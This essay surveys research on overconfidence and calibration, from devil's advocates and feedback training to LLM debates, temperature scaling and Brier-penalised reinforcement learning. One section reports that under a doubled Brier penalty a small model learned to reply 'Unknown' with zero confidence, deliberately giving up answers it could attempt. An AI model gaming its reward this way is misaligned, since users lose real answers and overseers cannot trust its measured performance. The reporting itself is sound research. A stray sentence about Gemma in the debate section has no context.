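This is a clear failure, but it doesn't quite contradict the earlier experiment. With groups of this size, the true difference in confidence could be nearly 4 points in either direction, and listing reasons had lowered confidence by only 2.3 points in 1980. The study rules out a large effect on lawyers, but not one as small as the original. Trial lawyers may also be unusual, because they spend much of their time at work anticipating what the other side will say. Being asked for reasons may not have made them think of anything new, and 18 of them declined to give any.

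Sieck and colleagues found a way to make people consider the other answer without asking them for reasons. Suppose someone has chosen Stratford over London as Shakespeare's birthplace. She then sees each town on its own and gives the probability that Shakespeare was born there. If she says 80% for Stratford and 40% for London, the total is 120%, so at least one figure is too high. In two experiments, people were less confident and less overconfident when they judged the options separately. Sieck and colleagues think that people normally fix on the more familiar option and explain to themselves why it is true, whereas separate questions make them do this for each option.

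### Listing what one doesn't know

People can also be overconfident because they overlook what they don't know. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues compared two prompts given to people after they chose an answer. One prompt asked for two reasons in favour of an option they had rejected. The other asked for two pieces of missing information that would help them decide. For example, if the question was which of four cars has the largest engine, it would help to know what kind of car a Mazda CX-5 is. In one study, 254 people answered eight questions with four options each.

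| | No prompt | Reasons for another option | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 61.1% | 61.4% | 56.8% |
| Accuracy | 37.6% | 44.2% | 41.3% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 23.5 | 17.2 | 15.5 |

People who argued for another option were no less confident than those with no prompt, but they got more answers right. Walters and colleagues suggest that these people sometimes saw a stronger case for another option and switched to it. In the first experiment by Koriat and colleagues, most of the fall in overconfidence also came from better answers. Considering the opposite may therefore help people find a better answer at least as much as it helps them judge the one they have already chosen.

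The gain in accuracy didn't appear in the next study, which drew two-option questions at random from a set of more than 778,000. In that study, 250 people answered ten questions without a prompt and then ten with one of the two prompts. Listing missing information reduced overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8. Arguing for the other option reduced it from 4.5 to 3.4. That second reduction wasn't statistically significant, but neither was the difference between the two prompts.

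Walters and colleagues also checked whether people had written lower numbers only because they thought they were expected to. On topics where people were normally overconfident, such as the calories in food, listing missing information cut overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. On topics where people were already calibrated or slightly underconfident, it made almost no difference. This is what a good correction should do, but the difference between the two kinds of topic narrowly missed statistical significance.

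The method only works for people who know enough to recognise what is missing. In the researchers' example, an analyst judging whether Iraq had nuclear weapons in 2003 could ask whether it had enriched uranium. Someone who didn't know that such weapons need enriched uranium would never put it on the list.

### Giving the job to someone else

Organisations can make arguing the opposite case part of their procedures. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, suggest that parole boards could state why the opposite decision might be right, though they list no study that has tested whether this reduces discrimination. But people find it hard to argue against an answer they have already chosen, which is a reason to give the job to someone else.

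For centuries, the Catholic Church had an official argue against candidates for sainthood. The Promoter of the Faith, popularly known as the devil's advocate, looked for faults in the evidence of their virtue and miracles. Pope Sixtus V formally established the office in 1587, and John Paul II greatly reduced its role in 1983. Its long history doesn't show whether it made the Church's decisions more accurate, because there is no independent record of who is a saint to check them against.

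Management researchers have tested the role in experiments, mostly by measuring the quality of decisions. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of business students work on a company's problem in one of three ways. Some groups used a devil's advocate, who criticised a proposed plan. Others used *dialectical inquiry*, in which part of the group drew up a rival plan from opposing assumptions. The rest talked until they agreed. Judges rated the recommendations from the devil's advocate and dialectical inquiry groups higher than those from the consensus groups. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the decision.

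In a 1990 review that combined the results of such experiments, Charles Schwenk found that people did better with a devil's advocate than with a single unchallenged expert recommendation. The results for dialectical inquiry were less clear. Neither work shows whether an advocate improves calibration. A group could choose a better plan after hearing objections and still be far too sure that it would succeed, perhaps surer because the plan had survived criticism.

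Collins's *Improving deliberation* describes the evidence for devil's advocates as mixed and heavily dependent on context, with less research on real organisations. It also describes an experiment by Janet Sniezek in which small groups of students predicted sales at a campus shop, and their forecasts were compared with actual sales. Some groups started from the average of their members' estimates and listed reasons why sales might be higher or lower, which reduced their error by 1.3%. Groups that just discussed the question until they agreed reduced it by 0.8%, and groups that chose one member to make the forecast reduced it by 7.5%. The groups were small and had only one kind of task, so the exact figures mean little, but they give no sign that looking for objections makes forecasts much more accurate.

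### Role-played and authentic dissent

Collins also asks whether people will discount objections from someone who doesn't believe them. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* by comparing groups in which one person really held a minority view with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. People facing a real dissenter produced more and better ideas, even compared with people facing a devil's advocate who was known to hold the position she argued for.

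In a related experiment published the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for their original view. The two experiments measured people's ideas and thoughts, not their accuracy or calibration. But Koriat and colleagues found that confidence rises with the number and strength of supporting reasons, so an advocate who provokes people into defending their view might leave them more confident in it.

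It is reasonable to discount the fact that an assigned devil's advocate disagrees. Suppose a woman is 90% confident in a yes-or-no answer, and a colleague who is independently right 70% of the time disagrees with her. The disagreement alone should lower her confidence to 79%, before she hears any argument. If the colleague had been told to disagree, the disagreement would not be evidence against her answer, and she should stay at 90%. But she should not discount the colleague's argument as well, because an error in her reasoning is just as damaging whoever points it out and for whatever reason.

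A group that has kept a record of its members' first answers can look for someone who originally disagreed and ask that person to argue against the group's answer. The others would then hear an objection from someone who believes it. But this isn't possible when everyone made the same mistake, and an assigned advocate may then be the only person looking for it.

### How far an objection should move confidence

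An advocate is most useful if she finds more flaws in wrong answers than in right ones. Say a person is 90% confident in each of 1,000 answers and is well calibrated, so 900 are right. The advocate finds a serious flaw in 60% of the wrong answers and what looks like a serious flaw in 5% of the right ones.

| | Flaw found | No flaw found |
|---|---|---|
| 900 right answers | 45 | 855 |
| 100 wrong answers | 60 | 40 |
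| Share right | 43% | 96% |

A person who is 90% confident should lower her confidence to about 43% if the advocate finds a flaw, and raise it to about 96% if the advocate looks just as hard and finds nothing. The advocate finds a flaw in only 105 of the 1,000 cases, so the person's average confidence is still 90%.

Her average confidence has to stay the same if she updates correctly. If she expected the advocate's work to lower it on average, she would already have a reason to lower it. The advocate improves her discrimination, which is her ability to separate doubtful answers from sound ones. This accounts for the entire fall in her Brier score, from 0.09 to about 0.064.

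An advocate who always lowers confidence corrects only people who were already overconfident. Suppose someone says 90% and is right 90% of the time. If she dropped to 80% after every session, whatever the advocate found, her Brier score would get worse, from 0.09 to 0.10. The same drop would improve the score of someone who says 90% but is right 80% of the time.

An overconfident person also needs more than the advocate's findings. Suppose she says 90% but is right only 70% of the time. With the same advocate, her answers have a 16% chance of being right when the advocate finds a flaw and an 85% chance when it doesn't. If she starts from 90% and updates perfectly, she will say 43% and 96%, which are both too high.

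An objection also deserves less weight when the advocate finds one easily. A determined advocate might find apparent flaws in 90% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones. If a group is 90% confident in an answer, an objection from her should lower its confidence only to 83%. If she could make an equally convincing case against any answer, her case should not change the group's confidence at all. A group can estimate these rates only if somebody records the advocate's objections and later checks which answers were right.

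Most of the experiments on people report only whether confidence fell on average, not whether it fell for the right answers or the wrong ones. The best indication comes from the first experiment by Koriat and colleagues, where resolution, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, doubled from 0.009 to 0.018 after people listed reasons. An advocate should bring this kind of improvement, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

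### When both debaters expect to win

Language models can produce objections quickly and cheaply, and two models can argue opposite sides. But models that argue for a side may be poor judges of how the argument is going. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 debates on government policy among ten models. Each model argued an assigned side in an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, it privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

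Only one side can win a debate, so the two debaters' estimates of their own chances of winning should average 50%. A higher average shows overconfidence, regardless of who won. This was useful because the AI judges in the study often disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

| Average stated chance of winning | After opening speech | After closing speech |
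|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Two copies of the same model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, told the chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended up putting their chance of winning at 75% or higher. On average, the models became more confident during the debates, even though the debates should have given them reasons to doubt themselves. Gemma, by contrast, overreacted to opposing advice about latitudes, perhaps because it had no assigned side to defend.

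The debate format may have contributed to the increase. When a model stated its chances, it had read its own latest speech but not its opponent's, so it had always seen one more speech for its side than against it, though a good judge would allow for that. The bets were also about winning a debate, not about whether a policy is right, and even an honest advocate with a weak case could expect to beat an opponent with a weaker one. The ten models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, are now old, but the results are still a reason not to let a model that wrote an objection also decide how much the objection should count.

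Prasad and Nguyen also tried a version of considering the opposite, telling the models to think about why they would win but also why their opponent could win. Average confidence then rose from 67.0% to 70.1%, a much smaller increase than without the prompt, but the models still ended 20 points too confident.

### Models that agree too easily

In other experiments, models can change their answers. Each model answers a question, reads the others' answers and answers again, for several rounds. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, NeurIPS 2024) shows mathematically how these rounds can reinforce an error.

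In their account, a model that reads the other answers treats each one as further evidence about what the question means or what the answer is. The effects multiply, so if one response makes a mistaken idea 1.5 times as likely relative to the correct one, five similar responses make it 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as likely, even though five copies of the same model are not independent sources.

Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical models grows, the chance that another round of debate will change the idea they favour approaches zero. They also prove that the expected accuracy of the final answers falls as more of the models share a misconception. The proofs simplify how real models work by assuming that a model's next answer depends only on its own parameters and the idea it has settled on. But they explain why similar models can agree on an answer in a debate without testing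 it.

The researchers suggest keeping only the most varied responses between rounds, or having a model look for misconceptions and try to refute them. These changes improved results on four sets of questions with the models of the time. The second change effectively makes a model the devil's advocate, but that model may still miss a misconception it shares.

### Deliberation meant to improve calibration

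Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation*, designed a discussion between models specifically to improve confidence figures. It has two stages:

1. Several models answer a question with different methods, such as searching the web or writing a program, and state their confidence. The system groups together answers that mean the same thing.
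2. A new set of models argues for these answers. Each model is assigned one answer to defend, and the models rate one another's arguments and check facts. Each then sees an argument for its answer and one against it, votes again and gives a new confidence.

The final answer is the majority's choice, and its confidence is an average of the new figures. The models that argued were all copies of GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

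This method had the lowest expected calibration error of the methods tested on four of six sets of questions. But a simpler method, which combined the stated confidence with the agreement among six answers, had a better Brier score on four of the six sets.

On ambiguous questions, for example, deliberation had a calibration error of 0.026, against 0.052 for the simpler method, but a worse Brier score, 0.126 against 0.098. Its percentages matched its overall success rate more closely, but apparently its answers were less accurate or its percentages separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Someone who wanted to know which answers to check would probably have done better with the simpler method. The deliberation system also combined argument with web searches, programs and fact-checking, so even its better results don't show how much the arguments contributed.

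### A model as the group's advocate

A model can also play devil's advocate for people, who then don't have to worry about offending a colleague in that unpopular role. Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024). Groups made decisions with recommendations from an AI system, and a language model argued against either the recommendation or the group's majority.

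The researchers found some evidence that a model arguing against an AI system's recommendation could help groups more often accept the system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. People generally didn't find the task much more work with this devil's advocate. The experiment measured how people used advice, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration, so it doesn't show whether the groups' confidence matched how often they were right.

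In *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025), Lee, Kim and colleagues describe a prototype that combines an artificial devil's advocate with real dissent. A group member who is reluctant to disagree openly can give her view to a language model, which rewords it and presents it to the group without identifying her. This protects her from pressure, and the argument still comes from someone who believes it. But the others can't tell that a colleague disagrees with them, so they may discount the objection as something the model would have said anyway.

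## Scoring confidence against outcomes

To find out how often someone is wrong when she says she is 90% confident, somebody has to write down her answers and percentages, wait for the outcomes and count the errors. An objection can expose a mistake in one answer, but it can't show this error rate. The count doesn't depend on how persuasive her reasons were, and anyone who has it can correct the percentages she gives next.

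The record is less useful if she writes down something other than what she thinks, so the choice of score matters.

### Scores that reward honest percentages

A *scoring rule* turns a stated confidence and an outcome into a number. When the number is a penalty, the rule is *proper* if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty.

The Brier score is proper because its calibration error is zero when the stated confidence matches the true chance. If a person's answer has a 70% chance of being right, she can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.27 for saying 95%.

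Squaring the gap is essential. If the penalty were the gap itself, an honest 70% would give her an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a claim of 100% would give her only 0.30. She would do best to claim certainty whenever she thought she was more likely to be right than wrong.

The logarithmic score, which developers use as the penalty in pretraining, is also proper. Unlike the Brier score, it has no upper limit, so one wrong answer given with 100% confidence receives an infinite penalty. This difference causes problems when developers use the score to train a model.

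### Whether people learn from outcomes

In the card game bridge, players bid for a contract to win a certain number of tricks, and they find out within minutes whether they made it. Gideon Keren (1987), in *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge*, had players judge their chances of making their contracts. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, report that Keren's experts were extremely well calibrated and his less experienced players were overconfident. Keren attributed the difference to the experts' greater practice at a highly structured task with regular feedback. But he compared different people, so it is also possible that players who judge their chances well are more likely to become experts.

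Training experiments avoid that problem by following the same people. In 1980, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people between three and eleven sets of 200 questions. After each set, the participants saw graphs of their calibration and discussed the results with the experimenters. Calibration improved, mostly after the first session. Pulford and Colman (1997) write in *Overconfidence* that the improvement carried over to some other tasks but not all, and that people who were well calibrated to begin with didn't improve. They also point out that there were only 12 participants, all acquaintances of the experimenters. In a month-long study in 1988, Sharp, Cutler and Penrod also gave people a detailed statistical breakdown of their performance, but found no significant improvement.

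Few people receive a graph of their calibration, so Pulford and Colman tested a simpler kind of feedback that people get in everyday life. They read 20 trivia questions to each of 150 students and told half the students the correct answer after every question. The feedback had no significant effect on overconfidence, but 20 answers would have given even a student who noticed every mistake little evidence about their calibration.

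Sieck and Arkes tried longer records. Their participants played lawyers who had to predict whether prospective jurors supported assisted suicide for the terminally ill, based on five facts about each juror, such as age and party. The jurors were real people who had answered a national survey. After a practice block, participants judged 60 new jurors without feedback. The researchers tried three kinds of feedback on the practice block:

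- the correct answer after each of 120 jurors
- the correct answers, plus a bar graph of average confidence and accuracy at the end
- a graph after 60 jurors, followed by questions that participants had to answer from memory: their average confidence, their accuracy, and which way and how far they should adjust

In some conditions, participants could also look up the prediction of a statistical equation, which was right about 74% of the time on new jurors. The table compares the final 60 judgments of people without and with each kind of feedback. (The second row leaves out participants whom the researchers also told to monitor their own performance.)

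| Feedback | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, no equation | 76% → 75% | 61% → 62% | 15 → 13 |
| Graph, equation available | 74% → 73% | 67% → 67% | 7 → 6 |
| Graph and questions, equation available | 74% → 74% | 64% → 68% | 10 → 6 |
| Graph and questions, no equation | 74.6% → 71.1% | 56.1% → 57.7% | 18.5 → 13.4 |

Neither of the first two kinds of feedback reduced overconfidence significantly. The third did, because people looked at the equation for 68% of the jurors instead of 48% and so got more answers right. Their confidence did not fall, as the third row shows. Confidence fell only in the small separate test in the last row, which had no equation, and the 3.5-point drop was significant only on a one-sided test. People in that test were still overconfident by about 13 points. The feedback may have been most useful for getting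 people to accept help.

Sieck and Arkes suggest that people dismissed the simple graph by telling themselves that the first jurors had been unusually tricky, or that they themselves couldn't be such bad judges. Feedback can also make people overcompensate and become underconfident. Pulford and Colman describe an experiment in which this happened to people who thought they were doing well and then learned they were doing badly.

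Better results came from a two-year geopolitical forecasting tournament. Barbara Mellers and colleagues trained some of the forecasters to avoid common biases, look for comparable past cases and average several estimates (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). The training made them better at choosing suitable percentages (calibration) and at telling likely events from unlikely ones (resolution). Both trained and untrained forecasters received scores, so this is stronger evidence for teaching people how to forecast than for scoring them.

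In all the successes, outcomes arrive fairly quickly, there are many similar cases, and people state explicit probabilities that someone can check. Weather forecasters work under the same conditions and are also quite well calibrated. But these conditions aren't sufficient, because the students who learned the answer after each of 120 jurors met them all and didn't measurably improve. People who are told only whether each answer was right still have to work out how often they are right when they say 80%. The third kind of feedback gave students that figure and required them to state what it implied.

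### Rescaling a model's probabilities

Even if the answerer learns nothing from a record, someone else can use it to correct the percentages. *Temperature scaling* is a common way to do this for language models and other neural networks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularised it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*.

A network that chooses between several options first computes a score *z* for each one, then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number *T* before the conversion:

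probability of option *i* = e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ e^(*zⱼ*/*T*)

The sum runs over all the options. At *T* = 1, the probabilities stay the same. A larger *T* brings them closer together, and a smaller *T* spreads them apart. To choose *T*, an analyst tries different values on a set of questions with known answers and keeps the value that gives the lowest average penalty, usually the logarithmic penalty.

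If the scores for three options are 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. Dividing the scores by *T* = 2 gives 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. The first option still ranks first, because dividing numbers by the same positive amount can't change their order. The model therefore gives the same answers and gets the same number right, but its confidence is lower. If a person says 95% on questions with two options but is right 70% of the time, a *T* of about 3.5 corrects the 95% to 70%.

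The method has the same limits as that correction. It does little for discrimination, because with two options it can't change how the model's answers rank by confidence, and with three or more it can change the ranking only somewhat. A single *T* also moves every probability in the same direction. If a model is overconfident on logic puzzles and underconfident on science trivia, as many of the models Michael and colleagues tested were, a *T* that corrects its confidence on the puzzles will make its underconfidence on the trivia worse. And temperature scaling needs the model's internal scores, so it can't be applied directly to a percentage that a chatbot writes in its reply.

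### Rewarding calibration in training

Developers can also change the training itself. In *reinforcement learning*, a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual reward for questions with checkable answers is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which leaves a model no reason to admit that it is guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty:

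reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

For example, an answer might have a 30% chance of being right. If the model's stated confidence is 95%, the reward is 1 − 0.0025 when the answer is right and −0.9025 when it is wrong, which averages about −0.33. If the stated confidence is 30%, the reward is 0.51 when the answer is right and −0.09 when it is wrong, which averages 0.09. The usual reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, averages 0.30 whatever the stated confidence.

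If a model's stated confidence matches its chance *p* of being right, it scores *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, incurs no Brier penalty but scores a total of 0.

If the Brier penalty is weighted too heavily, a deliberate mistake can score better than an honest attempt. When the penalty counts double, the honest model scores *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%. The answer with a 30% chance scores −0.12, while a deliberate mistake at 0% confidence scores 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that this happens in practice. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs,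 and removed some of the paragraphs so that many questions lacked the necessary evidence.

| Accuracy after training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under the double penalty, the model lost the largest share of its accuracy on hard questions, as expected from the arithmetic. It sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The penalty barely reduced accuracy on one set of maths problems but cut it to nearly zero on another, so we can't tell from the arithmetic when a model will learn to reply this way. The logarithmic score is riskier still because its penalty is unlimited, and Tan and colleagues saw similar losses in accuracy when they gave it the same weight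 as correctness.

### Gains in and outside the training domain

Damani and colleagues trained a somewhat larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, once on a similar version of HotpotQA and once on maths problems. They tested it on the same kind of question and on several other sets of questions.

| | Accuracy | Discrimination | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
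| HotpotQA, with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Six other sets, correctness only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Six other sets, with Brier penalty | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Maths, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Maths, with Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Five other sets, correctness only | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Five other sets, with Brier penalty | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

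The model with the ordinary reward performed almost exactly as if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer. On HotpotQA it was wrong 37% of the time, and its calibration error was 0.37. The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point. It also improved discrimination, which relabelling the percentages couldn't have done.

Most of the gain seems to come from the reward. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a percentage reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.09 even without writing such an analysis.

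The results are less impressive outside the training domain. The trained model's calibration error was 0.21, which is still large, though lower than the untrained model's 0.40. A separate model trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right had a calibration error nearly as low, at 0.24, but its discrimination was only 0.58. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their model could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

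Follow-up work has tried to make the stated confidence more useful. *RL-ARC* has a model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) has the user specify a target, such as 80% accuracy, and the model must either answer or decline instead of stating a percentage. The penalty for a wrong answer rises with the target, as in the scoring scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed.

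An earlier attempt at this had failed because the model did not respond to the target. He and colleagues traced the failure to the training method, which compares a batch of answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. When a batch contains only right and wrong answers, this cancels the size of the penalty, so a mistake counts the same at a target of 10% as at 90%. They removed the division and limited the largest penalties in other ways. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, a model with 4 billion parameters went from declining about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, nine points short of the highest target.

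They also compared their method with the Brier reward, using a fixed rule to discard answers whose stated confidence was below the target. With the 4-billion-parameter model, their method's accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 1.3 points, compared with 9.0 for the Brier reward. But their method did worse on a score that also counts the right answers a model misses by declining to answer. With a 30-billion-parameter model, it did better on both measures. On SimpleQA, the larger model's shortfall was about 37 points with either method, as it was with ordinary training, although their method led it to give fewer wrong answers.

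All of these experiments used small open models, so they don't show how well the largest commercial models would respond to the same training.

### When the record runs out

Small errors in confidence take especially long to detect when a person is nearly certain of her answers. Someone who says she is 99% sure but is right 97% of the time makes three times as many mistakes as her stated confidence implies, yet she still has about a 5% chance of getting 100 answers in a row right. One-off questions, such as whether a new kind of treaty will hold, have no record of their own. Anyone who judges such an answer by the person's record on other questions has to decide which past cases count.

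Scoring forecasts before their deadlines can distort a forecaster's record. Suppose an analyst gives each of 100 companies a 30% chance of failing within ten years, and she is perfectly calibrated. After two years, perhaps eight have failed. The other 92 forecasts are still open, because a company counts as a survivor only after the full ten years. Scoring only the eight settled forecasts would make her look badly underconfident about failure, because all eight companies failed. Scoring her fairly requires waiting until the ten years are up or using forecasts with shorter deadlines.

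Some outcomes are never observed. An employer learns how the people she hired turned out, but not how the people she rejected would have done, so she can check her judgment only on those she hired. Sometimes the recorded outcome differs from the one that matters. Damani and colleagues marked a HotpotQA answer right only if it exactly matched the expected text. A model trained that way learns to estimate the chance that its wording will match, which can be lower than the chance that its answer is true.

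A good record can also go out of date. The drop in calibration between HotpotQA and other questions shows how much a change of subject can matter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that the Brier reward gives a model the right incentive but doesn't guarantee calibration, and recommends checking the result on separate data. A new version of a model, or the same version with a search tool, may also be right more often or less often than before when it gives 90% confidence. A company can build a new record in an afternoon by testing the new version on a thousand questions with known answers, as long as the questions resemble those its users ask and the answers weren't in the training data.
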